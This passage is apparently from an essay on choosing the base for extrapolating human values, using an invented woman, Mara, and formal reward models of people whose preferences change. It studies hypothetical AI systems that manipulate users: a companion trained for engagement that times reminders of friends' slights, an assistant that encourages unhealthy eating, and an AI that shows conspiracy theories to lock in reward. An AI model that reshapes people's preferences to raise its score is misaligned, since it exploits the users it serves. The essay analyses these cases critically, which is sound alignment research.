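But most of those earlier people lived before science, and many took slavery, the subjection of women and the killing of outsiders for granted. A designer who wants to escape ten years of AI influence this way has to accept far more superstition and hope that extrapolation removes it. The machine would also have to work out what people in North America valued at the end of the last ice age from stone points and a few bones. It would still need a date for each person, because a hunter at twenty and the same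 hunter dying at sixty may have disagreed as much as the two Maras do.

A narrower version would rely only on the likes and dislikes that people inherit, such as pleasure in children, gardens and play. These have probably changed little since our species began, and talking to a chatbot doesn't alter a person's genes. But inherited tastes leave a lot open. Nearly everyone is born needing company, but that need doesn't determine whether the company has to be human, because for three hundred thousand years people had hardly any other kind. The designer might use inherited tastes to choose between two otherwise equal futures, but can't use them to decide which Mara to believe.

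### People as they would have been without AI

If the worry is AI influence, the natural remedy is to remove only that influence. Mara at forty in a world without AI has had ten more years of work, friends and mistakes. Her figure has fallen by ten evenings because of age, with no change caused by her companion. This is the only candidate that separates growing older from being influenced, and its figure in the table, 80, is the one most people would probably call her real preference.

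Anyone who wants to start from a world without AI influence has to specify what that world is like. A humanity willing to ban AI would be much more frightened of disasters than ours, and would bring that caution to every other question. If AI existed but took great care not to affect what people value, it is hard to see how it could do anything useful. Chess programs changed how people play the game and how they feel about it without ever arguing with anyone. A medical AI that cured cancer would change what people fear, how they plan and whom they thank.

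Mara's own history raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Without the companion, she might have married the man from the choir, been lonely and joined a church, or moved to Lisbon. Small accidents have large effects over ten years, and each of these lives would have left her with different values. The figure of 80 can only be an average over many possible Maras, and a machine might estimate it more confidently for a population than for her.

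One response is to simulate many alternative histories instead of looking for the single true one. The designer starts with the world just before superintelligence, makes tiny random changes to it, and has the machine work out how each version would develop. The designer then discards the histories in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future. The people in each remaining history rank all the outcomes. Each group will probably rank its own outcome first, which gives every outcome one first-place vote, so the lower rankings decide and the winner is the outcome that people from the other histories dislike least.

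This relies on broad patterns being easier to forecast than particular events, as climate is easier to forecast than next month's weather. It would dilute influence that depended on an accident, such as which company led the market, but it would not remove influence common to all the histories. If companions are charming in every history, they will have charmed every jury. The histories might also stop being independent. If their inhabitants adopt the same rule and start imitating whatever their neighbours are predicted to approve, their views will converge, and a hundred matching opinions will be no more informative than one.

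Even a perfect calculation of what Mara would value without AI influence would remove some legitimate changes along with the contamination. AI influence includes learning to read with an AI tutor, or leaving a violent husband after an AI explained where to get help. A version of Mara without any of that influence would be the right starting point only if nothing people learned from AI deserved to count.

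### A base that changes with people

All of these options choose a starting point once. A designer could instead keep renewing the base, so that the machine always works from people as they currently are. This fits much of what Yudkowsky wanted. He meant CEV to start a process rather than finish one, and he hoped that as people grew wiser, their direct votes would gradually replace the machine's estimate of what they would want. A renewed base lets people change their minds about the machine's purposes. Under a fixed base, a superintelligence would enforce Mara's extrapolated wishes on great-grandchildren who never met her, unless its first act was to hand the decision on.

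The objection to a renewed base is that nothing keeps it near where it began. The machine affects what people want, acts on what they want, and then affects them again. Each step can look like an improvement to the people who take it. Mara is content with 60 evenings at forty and with 30 at fifty. She need not be deceived at either age, and no one ever chooses the overall change. If genes and brains become easy to change, people's values could end up very far from where they started.

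Arbital objects to having an AI act on what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI would itself affect the answer. This objection applies fully to a renewed base, which carries out the same plan in stages. The AI would wait for those opinions instead of predicting them, and would have a thousand years to affect them.

The entry's other worry, that people might bliss themselves out without any help from AI, is an objection to all the later dates and to the world without AI, because time alone does not improve people. Arbital's alternative is to count as progress only the changes that come from knowledge, argument and self-understanding. A designer could then start from an early date without being limited to the values people held at that time. But this alternative has the gaps described above, since Mara's attachment came from none of those three sources and may survive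 all of them.

A compromise would combine the renewed base with an earlier one. Suppose the machine gives equal weight to Mara at thirty and to Mara as she is now. The result is 75 evenings with friends at launch and 60 ten years later. The drift continues at half the speed, but it has a floor, because the result would be 45 even if the current Mara wanted no evenings with friends. Somebody has to decide how much weight the earlier base gets before seeing how society develops. If later generations can reduce that weight, it will not constrain them. If they cannot, the machine has to resist their attempts to do so, and people who have died keep an influence over the result that the living can never remove.

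### America in 1800

The case against an early date is that it freezes the moral errors of its time. Yudkowsky illustrates this when discussing whether programmers should look at the predicted outcome of CEV before letting it run. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asks, and imagines Americans of 1800 being shown America in 2000. Abolitionists might be pleased about the end of slavery. Others would see a federal government forcing a few people's opinions on every state. Most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky expects that however well the far future goes, something about it will horrify us in the same way, precisely because it went well.

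He was writing about a veto over the result, not a starting point. The Americans in his example react with the values they held in 1800, before any extrapolation. An extrapolation from 1800 would first give them the facts about the people they enslaved, two centuries of argument and a good look at their own motives, and it might well lead them to values we would recognise. Starting from an early date therefore preserves only the errors that extrapolation cannot remove.

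The charge against a late date depends on the same thing. Starting from people's values at launch lets AI write its own instructions only to the extent that extrapolation fails to remove AI's influence on those values. A defender of launch therefore can't claim both that slaveholders would have stayed slaveholders under extrapolation and that extrapolation will remove the influence of Mara's companion. A defender of the early date can't claim the reverse either. If extrapolation is powerful, both charges fail and the date hardly matters, but if it is weak, both succeed.

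Three differences partly break the tie, mostly in favour of the earlier date. First, going back to the eve of powerful AI might lose ten or twenty years of moral progress rather than two hundred, though a society full of AI could move faster than America did. Second, nobody chose the slaveholders' opinions for their ability to survive extrapolation, whereas someone who wanted to influence a launch base would have every reason to prefer changes that the procedure leaves alone. Third, it is easier to add knowledge than to remove an attachment. Extrapolation can give Mara at thirty everything that people found out over the next ten years, but it has no comparably simple way of removing an attachment from Mara at forty.

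The last of these is less secure than it looks. People learn morality from experience as well as from arguments. Many have dropped a prejudice after working beside someone for a year, when arguments had failed to persuade them. If Mara learned something about her companion in that way, her younger self may take a report of it for a sales pitch. The extrapolation could instead give her younger self ten imagined years with the companion, but that would reproduce the influence that the early date was meant to avoid.

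Whichever date the designers prefer, they have reason to fix it before they know what it implies, because otherwise they could use the date to choose the future they want. Yudkowsky would allow programmers perhaps three attempts at defining the procedure if the first result was unacceptable. Choosing one of three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. He would be extremely reluctant to let them go through sixteen, and he described searching among acceptable versions for one that suits the programmers as gerrymandering. A fifteen-year transition, with a snapshot of humanity at its start and at the end of each year, offers sixteen starting points, so designers who could compare the outcomes before choosing a date would have four bits of influence.

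The hardest case for an early commitment is how people should treat the AI systems themselves. Yudkowsky wondered which of our ordinary practices would one day look like crimes, and suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages as a possibility. Indifference to artificial minds is an obvious candidate for the next few decades, if some of those minds turn out to matter. But a charming companion would wear away that indifference whether or not they matter. At thirty, Mara thinks that switching off a companion is like switching off a lamp, but by forty she thinks it might be cruel. She is probably making a serious mistake at one of those ages. Choosing the earlier date does not settle which, and if she is wrong at thirty, the procedure will have to correct her mistake without using anything she lived through afterwards.

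## Arguments about when AI influence disqualifies a value

If Mara is wrong about her companion at thirty or at forty, a designer wants to know whether the companion's influence is a reason to discount what she now wants. One position is that a value is contaminated whenever a system with its own objectives produced it. Mara's attachment would be an example if a company had trained her companion to keep subscribers. The philosopher Jon Elster raised the general worry in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants when those wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". He was writing about utilitarianism, but the question applies equally to a procedure that starts from what people want.

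The opposite position is that parents, books and friends have always shaped people, and AI is one more cause. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come close to this position when they say that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. They collect much evidence that preferences change all the time. Values differ between generations, partly because of how secure people's early lives were. People often like an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong view before. Asking people what they want can also change their answer.

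Neither position works as it stands. A father who takes his daughter fishing because he wants company has an objective of his own, but that doesn't count against her love of fishing. Cults, too, have shaped people for a very long time, which doesn't make the values they produce any more legitimate.

An example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses, suggests a harder case for the first position. A woman's upbringing has taught her that a wife should obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't, because she thinks a good wife would not mind. Suppose a chatbot, trained only to keep people talking, asks her what she would do with that time if it were hers. A year later she thinks her time matters as much as her husband's. A system with its own objectives caused the change, but few people would want a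 designer to reverse it.

Nora Ammann takes a middle view in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A designer who discarded every value that AI had influenced would exclude the illegitimate changes but also block the legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a value changed, not on whether the new value is good. That is sensible in Mara's case, because she would judge the new value by different standards at thirty and at forty.

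### Three routes to the same Mara

Mara could reach her new value by very different routes. Suppose she asks an AI adviser whether she has been unfair to a neighbour who spends his evenings with an AI companion. The adviser gives her the best case on each side, tells her what researchers don't know and suggests she talk to her friends. She argues with them all winter, tries a companion herself and slowly comes to value it.

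Or suppose Mara downloads an AI companion whose maker trains it to maximise minutes of use. It never tells her anything false. But on nights when her friends expect her, she stays longer if it brings up some small slight of theirs that she once mentioned. The companion has picked up this pattern in training, and Mara has no idea.

Or suppose Mara's companion is honest and often urges her to go out, but her friends have companions too. A Thursday dinner that used to draw eight people draws five, then two. She begins to think the dinners were never much fun.

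All three histories could produce women of forty who value the same things and defend them in the same words. Philosophers use similar cases, called psychological twins. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) describes two people with identical minds, one of whom developed in the ordinary way while brainwashers implanted the other's values against her will. Most of us want to say that only the first holds her values autonomously, that is, by governing herself. Since their present minds are identical, Weimer concludes that the difference must lie in their histories.

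Harry Frankfurt, who explained free will in terms of a person's present desires, apparently denies that the history of those desires makes a difference. If he is right, a designer needs only a good scan of Mara at forty. Weimer's view would also require a record of how she came to have her desires. Yudkowsky seems to agree with Weimer, since his procedure uses the history of Fred's mind to find out why Fred wants to kill Steve.

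### Approval afterwards

Somebody who has lived with a value for years knows things about it that nobody else does. This is the basis for the later endorsement test, under which a change in values counts if the person approves of it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test among five constraints they would place on AI systems. Their version measures a person's dissatisfaction (D_refl) with how she came to have her preferences at the end of some period, judged by those same preferences (θ_T). They consider an AI's behaviour acceptable only if D_refl stays below a fixed tolerance.

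This test is unreliable on its own because the AI can change θ_T. Suppose we measure Mara's dissatisfaction by how many evenings in every hundred she regrets. A clumsy companion keeps her at home but doesn't change her old ideals, and at forty she regrets 30. A more thorough companion changes her ideals as well, and she regrets none. If the test allows up to 10, only the thorough companion passes. A designer who relied on this test alone would be lenient towards the most complete manipulation, because successful manipulation secures later endorsement.

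Asking Mara to reflect harder may not help. Weimer points out that a mind-controller can implant values without damaging his victim's ability to reflect. He can make those values so central to her identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them.

Friedman's example challenges a popular theory of autonomy, which says that people govern themselves when their ordinary desires match their higher-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to want. The wife's higher-order preference is for obedience, and it came from the same upbringing that a critic would question. The example also raises a problem for extrapolation. Yudkowsky would exclude Fred's desire to commit murder from his extrapolated volition because Fred's own ideals condemn hatred. The same reasoning would exclude the wife's dislike of the dishes, because her own ideals condemn it. More knowledge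 and argument might change her ideals first, but making people more like who they wish to be does not itself correct bad ideals.

Later disapproval is much better evidence than later approval. At forty, Mara has built a life around her companion and has a strong motive to defend that life. If she still wishes her values had never changed, a designer has good reason to discount the change.

### Approval beforehand

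Under the prior endorsement test, a change in someone's values counts if the person would have approved of it before it happened. The best thing about this test is that it relies on Mara's judgment at thirty, which can't have been influenced by a companion she had not yet met.

The weakness of giving a person's earlier self a veto over new values is that it can rule out growth the earlier self could not appreciate. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative because people cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Having a child is the standard example. Someone who finds babies dull may see only lost sleep in a devoted parent's life. Having a child looks irrational to her now, though it may look obviously right by the values she would acquire as a parent. If she did have a child, a designer who gave her earlier self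 a veto would have to discard her love for that child.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, thinks that some of these changes can be rational from the start. A man who falls asleep at jazz concerts may suspect that he is missing something and keep going to find out what. Callard calls his reasons proleptic, because they rest on a value he only partly grasps so far. He can endorse trying to love jazz before he can endorse loving it. Mara can do something similar when she seeks advice about her neighbour. A designer could reasonably accept a value if the person endorsed trying to acquire it beforehand, even if they hadn't yet endorsed the value itself.

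This still leaves out good changes that nobody intended. For example, a man might take in his orphaned nephew out of duty, expecting to hate it, and find that he would not give the boy up. The wife in Friedman's example would have refused in advance to let anyone talk her out of obedience.

A test of prior endorsement can also accept values it should reject. Weimer discusses Alice, an addiction specialist invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. After careful thought, Alice makes herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. It would be absurd to extrapolate from that craving just because she knowingly chose it.

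### True information and good reasons

Extrapolation works partly by giving people facts and arguments, so it would be odd to disqualify someone's values because facts and arguments had already changed them. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint along these lines, called epistemic integrity. For any belief that helps form a person's preferences, the AI may not act in a way that moves the belief further, on average, from what the evidence supports from one step to the next. The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements.

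The rule applies to what Mara believes rather than to what the AI tells her, which is a strength. If a string of true remarks about slights leaves her thinking that her friends insult her weekly, her beliefs have become less accurate and the companion has broken the rule. But training could produce a companion that gets around the rule by reminding her only of slights she already remembers correctly, at the moments when they hurt most. Her beliefs would remain as accurate as before, and she would still stay at home.

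Kanwal and Tran cite framing experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. The probabilities are identical and both descriptions are true. Whoever picks the description can therefore influence the choice without lying, and we cannot tell from accuracy alone which choice reflects the patient's real preference. Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists without containing a false sentence, is a more extreme case.

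Requiring good reasons as well would exclude too much. Few people could produce an argument for loving their home town or their brother. *Autonomy and History* defends the related point that many desires are autonomous even though they lacked a proper origin, or the person never deliberately decided to keep them, or both. If Mara had to justify every attachment by argument, many of her friendships at thirty would be disqualified along with her attachment to her companion.

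Colburn's test is better suited to the companion that times its remarks. He calls an influence covert when the real explanation for someone's commitment is hidden from her and would stop being the explanation if it weren't hidden. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and viewers buy some in the interval, believing that they simply fancy it. If they are told about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but they will either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the desire, which becomes an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold.

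A designer could try the same thing with Mara by telling her when the companion brings up her friends, and why. If her attachment could have grown only because she didn't know this, the influence was covert. This test doesn't require her to approve of anything. But Colburn offers freedom from covert influence only as a necessary condition of deciding for oneself, and Mara's case shows why it may not be enough. Slot machines work even on people who know exactly how they work, and many lonely customers would keep using a companion after the company disclosed how it was trained.

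### Consent and the ability to leave

Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far a person directs the change, and on whether she can slow, stop or redirect it as it happens. The man who learns to love jazz can skip the next concert, whereas a cult tries hard to stop a recruit from leaving. Ammann places recommender systems somewhere between these cases. Nobody forces a viewer to watch the next video, but the company's income affects which video comes next, and habit makes it harder to stop. Mara's tuned companion also falls between the two cases.

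Consenting to use an AI doesn't settle whether its influence disqualifies a value. When Mara downloads the AI companion, she agrees to talk with it, but she does not agree to start finding her friends tiresome, because she doesn't know that could happen. If her consent counted only when she foresaw and accepted the result, this would be the prior endorsement test again, with the same problems.

The ability to leave looks like a more useful test, but it has to be stated carefully. Weimer reports a condition of Mele's under which a person no longer holds a desire autonomously if she rationally judges that it would be best to lose it but cannot. By this condition, Alice's craving is correctly classed as non-autonomous. But Mara at forty sees no reason to give up her companion, so the condition would not disqualify her desire to stay even if she could never leave. Requiring that she be able to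 leave would be too strict, since most parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, and nobody can unlearn how to read.

On Mele's fuller account, a person is compelled to hold a value if, among other things, it came to her by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life, and she cannot practically shed it as a result. This account deals well with hypnosis and brain implants, and with the parents, whose love grew through years of ordinary care. It is harder to apply to conversation. Mara thought about her friends a great deal over those ten years, and her companion affected which thoughts she had and when. It is hard to say whether that bypassed her judgment or merely gave it poor material.

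Mara's freedom to quit the app matters little when her friends are the ones who leave, because she could delete it tonight and still have no one to eat with. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want, including their capacity to develop different preferences later. An honest AI companion might therefore help Mara keep the Thursday dinner going, but it can't do much if six of the eight guests would rather stay at home.

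### The history of a value

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test based directly on how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out the test's three conditions before criticising them. They are that (1) the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention, (2) nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance, and (3) her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), agreed that the test should cover values and character traits as well as desires, as it would have to in Mara's case.

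This test separates the honest adviser from the tuned companion better than the earlier tests do. Mara watched her view change over a winter of arguments with her friends and did not resist, but she would probably have resisted her companion at once if she had understood why it kept bringing up old slights.

Slow change makes the test harder to apply. In the invented figures for Mara's evenings, the share she spends with friends falls by four percentage points a year, or about one every three months. However carefully she watches, she finds little to resist in any single month. The designer could instead show her all ten years together, but he would have to choose whether to show them to Mara at thirty, which makes the test a form of prior endorsement, or at forty, which makes it a form of later endorsement.

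Christman later revised his account to something close to the second option. On the revised version, a value is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on how it arose. Weimer objects that her present mind determines her response, so the test will struggle to distinguish psychological twins. The twins' answers could differ, because they would be reflecting on different histories. But a companion whose influence was thorough enough could also leave Mara untroubled by the history of her attachment, and then Weimer's objection succeeds.

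Tests based on self-reflection are also difficult to apply in practice. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that they appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Mara, for example, won't remember which of three thousand conversations changed her mind. AI influence may be easier to reconstruct than a parent's because the company may have kept the transcripts, but a transcript does not show what she would have thought without the AI's influence.

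### Sour grapes

None of these tests works well for Mara, whose friends have drifted away. Elster's chapter takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. He calls the fox's new preference adaptive, because it has adjusted to what the fox can get. If only satisfying wants mattered, keeping the fox from the grapes would do him no harm, since he no longer wants them. A machine that took Mara at her word would likewise have little reason to bring back dinners she calls dull.

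Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have. He thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy and may support it. Colburn finds that Elster draws this distinction in several ways that don't match. In one place, Elster objects to adaptation because it happens "behind the back" of the person, but hunger and sleepiness also arise that way, and nobody objects to them. In another, he says drives produce adaptive preferences and higher-order preferences produce planned ones. But the wife in Friedman's example may have acquired her higher-order wish to be obedient because independent women had so few options.

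Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is a covert influence. The fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because they were out of reach. Mara could ask herself whether she would still think the dinners had been dull if she noticed that they became dull in her memory at about the time people stopped coming.

Deliberate adjustment is not always harmless either. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that people can compromise their own freedom by intentionally resigning themselves to oppression. Even the healthiest adjustment can mislead when choosing which values to extrapolate. A man serving a life sentence on an island may wisely teach himself not to miss his garden. His autonomy is intact, but if someone could free him, his contentment would be a poor guide to what he should have. A superintelligence may be able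 to remove a great many such constraints. AI influence can therefore contaminate people's values even when nobody's autonomy has suffered.

In the extrapolation, Mara could learn that the dinners might return, but this may not revive her taste for them. How much a designer should worry also depends on her friends. If each of them left after honest advice and long thought, Mara has lost something through other people's legitimate choices, like someone whose village has stopped speaking its dialect. If tuned companions kept her friends at home, the contamination reached Mara through her friends, and a designer who inspected only her own conversations would find nothing wrong.

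Suppose Mara at thirty would dislike all three outcomes and Mara at forty approves of all three. The tests then give these results.

| Test | Honest adviser | Tuned companion | Departing friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at thirty approves of the result | No | No | No |
| Mara at forty approves of the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True information and reasons did most of the work | Yes | No | No |
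| She agreed to the change and could have stopped it | Yes | Partly | No |
| She would have accepted the process had she watched it | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |

The two tests based on approval of the result give the same answer in every column, so neither can distinguish the adviser from the manipulator. The other tests can, but unlike the approval tests, they require someone to decide what counts as a good reason, a real exit or an acceptable process.

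### Limits on the amount of influence

A designer might hope to avoid such decisions by limiting how much an AI may change people in any direction. Kanwal and Tran call this bounded influence. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's actual policy with those expected under a baseline policy. The distance between the two may not exceed a limit, δ_max, at any step, and the sum of the distances over the whole period may not exceed a budget, B.

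On the figures used earlier, Mara at forty would spend 80 of every 100 evenings with friends in a world without AI, but before extrapolation she wants only 50. The gap grows by three evenings a year. If the limit, δ_max, is 10, the companion stays within it for three years and exceeds it in the fourth, when the gap reaches 12.

The limit catches slow drift that Mara wouldn't notice. But it treats her drift and the wife's new self-respect as the same kind of thing, and it permits any deception that loses her fewer than ten evenings. Much also depends on the baseline, since a companion could look harmless compared with one baseline and dangerous compared with another. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If her friends are the ones who leave, they leave whichever policy her own companion follows, so the measured gap is close to zero even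 though AI systems have together left her table empty.

Kanwal and Tran's inner coherence constraint has a similar gap. It limits the conflict between a person's passing wants, goals, identity and values. Mara wants to stay in, but she also values being a loyal friend. Kanwal and Tran hope that an AI will help people act on their deeper commitments, but the conflict would also disappear if Mara stopped caring about loyalty.

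They grant that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. They also accept that the structure of a model that includes changing preferences cannot by itself determine which changes are improvements, so its designers need further moral commitments.

### Standards for the companion's job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues would draw these commitments from outside the individual. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone means once her preferences change. They conclude that an AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system, they argue, should negotiate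 and agree on those standards.

This suggests judging a companion roughly as we judge a doctor or a teacher. A teacher may be doing her job well when she changes what her pupils care about. A doctor who makes his patients dependent on him is doing his job badly, even if they are grateful. Any decent standard for companions would presumably forbid timing reminders of old slights to keep someone at home. For the tuned companion, applying such a standard seems better than asking either Mara whether she approves, because the tuning might have changed her approval.

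It does less for the woman at the empty table, since her companion did its job well and perhaps her friends' companions did too. The standards may also depend on when people negotiate them. People who negotiate them after fifteen years of AI company may think a good companion should keep a person happily at home. A designer could avoid this by using standards agreed on early, but would then need a reason to trust the earlier negotiators over the later ones.

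Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the larger plan of aligning a single powerful system with the preferences of humanity as a whole. They want many AI systems that each follow agreed norms. Someone who accepts this view does not need an extrapolation base. If somebody else launches CEV, the role standards could still help a designer decide which past influences to discount.

### Whose standards?

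Colburn identifies a problem in Elster's account of autonomous desires. Elster cannot find a satisfactory definition of them, so he settles for whatever desires are left after removing those that bad mechanisms produced. But we can't tell which mechanisms are bad until we know what they damage. The designer faces a larger version of this problem, because "manipulation", "good reason" and "minimally rational" all depend on standards that have to come from somebody at some time.

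Yudkowsky would reply that people's own wishes should decide this. He wants volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so his procedure would first check which desires a person wants it to count. Designers then wouldn't have to impose a theory of manipulation. If Mara thinks desires produced by flattery shouldn't count, the procedure would exclude them.

Asking Mara which self to start from works if her younger and older selves agree. At forty she may regret the last ten years and choose her earlier self, who would have made the same choice. Or at thirty she may trust the judgment of a woman with ten more years' experience, and at forty she may still trust it. But if she approves of her own standards at each age and rejects those she holds at the other, her answer will depend on when she is asked. Each self may also defer to the other, the younger out of modesty and the older out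 of nostalgia, in which case asking them doesn't settle which one to use.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the procedure must begin somewhere, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He suggests that CEV might survey the possible starting definitions and the endpoints they lead to, in case one is clearly best. But this requires a standard for judging which is best. If Mara's two selves would pick different winners from the same survey, the survey only postpones their disagreement.

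It is more promising to ask both Maras about the process than about the outcome. They may disagree about the companion and still both object to the timed reminders. The designer can keep a value if both approve of how it arose, as they might with the honest adviser, and if both object, he can discount it without taking sides on AI companionship. This could resolve many cases, because people often agree about which methods of influence are unfair even when they disagree about much else.

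The test of informed approval fails when the influence has also changed how Mara judges influence. At forty, she reads the training records and isn't bothered. The company trained her AI companion to make her stay, but she thinks evolution did much the same to her friends. At thirty, she would have been furious. At either age, she would have the facts, have thought about them, and approve of her own standards.

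The designer then has to use some standards of his own. If he requires both Maras to approve of the process, the younger one gets a veto. If he accepts approval from either, a manipulator only has to win over the older one. A reasonable compromise is to let Mara at thirty set rules for how she may change, but not choose what she changes into. For example, she could forbid secret tuning but not an openly formed attachment to an AI.

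This leaves her later self freer to grow than a veto over results would. But it still depends on the earlier person being right about process, and Friedman's wife is wrong about it. She thinks a wife should never discuss her marriage with a stranger, so her rule would exclude the conversation that led her to value her own time. A designer who keeps the change anyway relies on his own view of how a woman should be free to change her mind, which neither version of her gave him.

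## Formal models of what each choice rewards an AI for doing

A designer who chooses a standard for judging Mara's values also gives an AI something to aim at. Suppose an AI spends ten years with her and is scored on how pleased she is at forty. It can raise that score by doing what she wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. The tests of legitimacy are for deciding whether such a change should count once it has happened. Mathematics can help with the separate question of whether the AI gains anything by causing the change.

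*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than nagging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The assistant has not malfunctioned, and it serves only Alice, but the goal of satisfying her gives it an incentive to change her.

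### A model of a person who can change

AI researchers usually use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe an AI that acts step by step. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon (H). The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that the AI can't change what she wants.

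The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues drops this assumption. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and each θ includes whatever affects how she rates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change either. R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

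Every version of the person can score every step, including steps at which she was in a different cognitive state. Mara at thirty has opinions about her evenings at forty, and vice versa. Let r(θ, t) be the score that version θ gives to step t. A DR-MDP has several sets of scores, where an ordinary MDP has only one, so somebody has to decide whose scores to add up.

Designers still face this decision if they treat the person's cognitive state as part of the world and use a single reward function, because that function needs a rule about whose opinion counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP in which each state records the whole history and the AI receives its total reward at the end. The new difficulty is therefore choosing the objective.

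The model defines what a person wants at a given time, her reward function, as whatever the best available method for learning preferences would infer about her then. Such methods pick up hunger, bias and false beliefs along with values, so a change in θ may be the kind of mistake that extrapolation corrects. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. That would be a start towards extrapolation, but their examples don't include it.

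### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob gives −100 to each step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and +10 (a figure from the appendix) to each step at which it does nothing. He gives the same scores to steps at which he would be a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he gives +100 to each step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and −100 to each step at which it does nothing.

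Over five steps, natural Bob scores doing nothing at 50 and constant influence at −500, while influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −500 and constant influence at 500. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reachable version of the person, meaning every version that some policy could bring about. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the AI never to influence him and influenced Bob wants it always to.

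One natural choice is real-time reward, which lets Bob score each step as he is at that step, since he is the one living through it. Natural Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100, but the theory turns him into influenced Bob, who gives the next four +100 each. Constant influence therefore earns 300 over five steps, while doing nothing earns 50. Over H steps the totals are 100H − 200 and 10H, so influence earns more only when the horizon is longer than two steps.

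A defender of real-time reward might say that if these numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this relies on two disputed assumptions: that a person's good is the sum of his good at each moment, and that a point from one version of him is worth the same as a point from another. Each version of Bob could also change his scores to influence the total. Natural Bob could protect himself by giving the first conspiracy theory −360, which would reduce the total for constant influence to 40. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores from 100 to 110, bringing the total to 80, and neither would have a reason to stop changing his scores.

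Real-time reward can even lead an AI to do what every version of a person opposes. In another of their examples, one version scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the other scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the AI never influenced the person, so there is no normative ambiguity. But the second version scores both actions higher, so the AI gains by keeping the person in that state. Over five steps, doing nothing earns a total of 25, while influencing the person four times and then stopping earns 85.

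An alternative, called initial reward, uses only the scores of Bob as he was at the start. If he starts in his natural state, constant influence is worth −500, so the AI leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, constant influence is worth 500 and doing nothing is worth −500. Suppose he then recovers by chance at the third step and wants the AI to leave him alone. The AI would influence him again, because it still maximises the scores he gave as a conspiracy theorist.

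Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the AI keeps a person in a particular cognitive state because of the scores it is maximising. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he will say he wants to remain a conspiracy theorist for as long as he is one.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two. In the table, θ_t is the person at step t, θ_0 the person at the start, θ_H the person at the end, and θ* a version the designers choose. The chance that the person would be in state θ at step t if the AI did nothing is p_t(θ). Sums are over all H steps unless otherwise noted, and the AI maximises their expected value. The last two columns give the totals over five steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

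| Objective | What the AI maximises | Constant influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t) | 300 | 50 |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | 500 | 50 |
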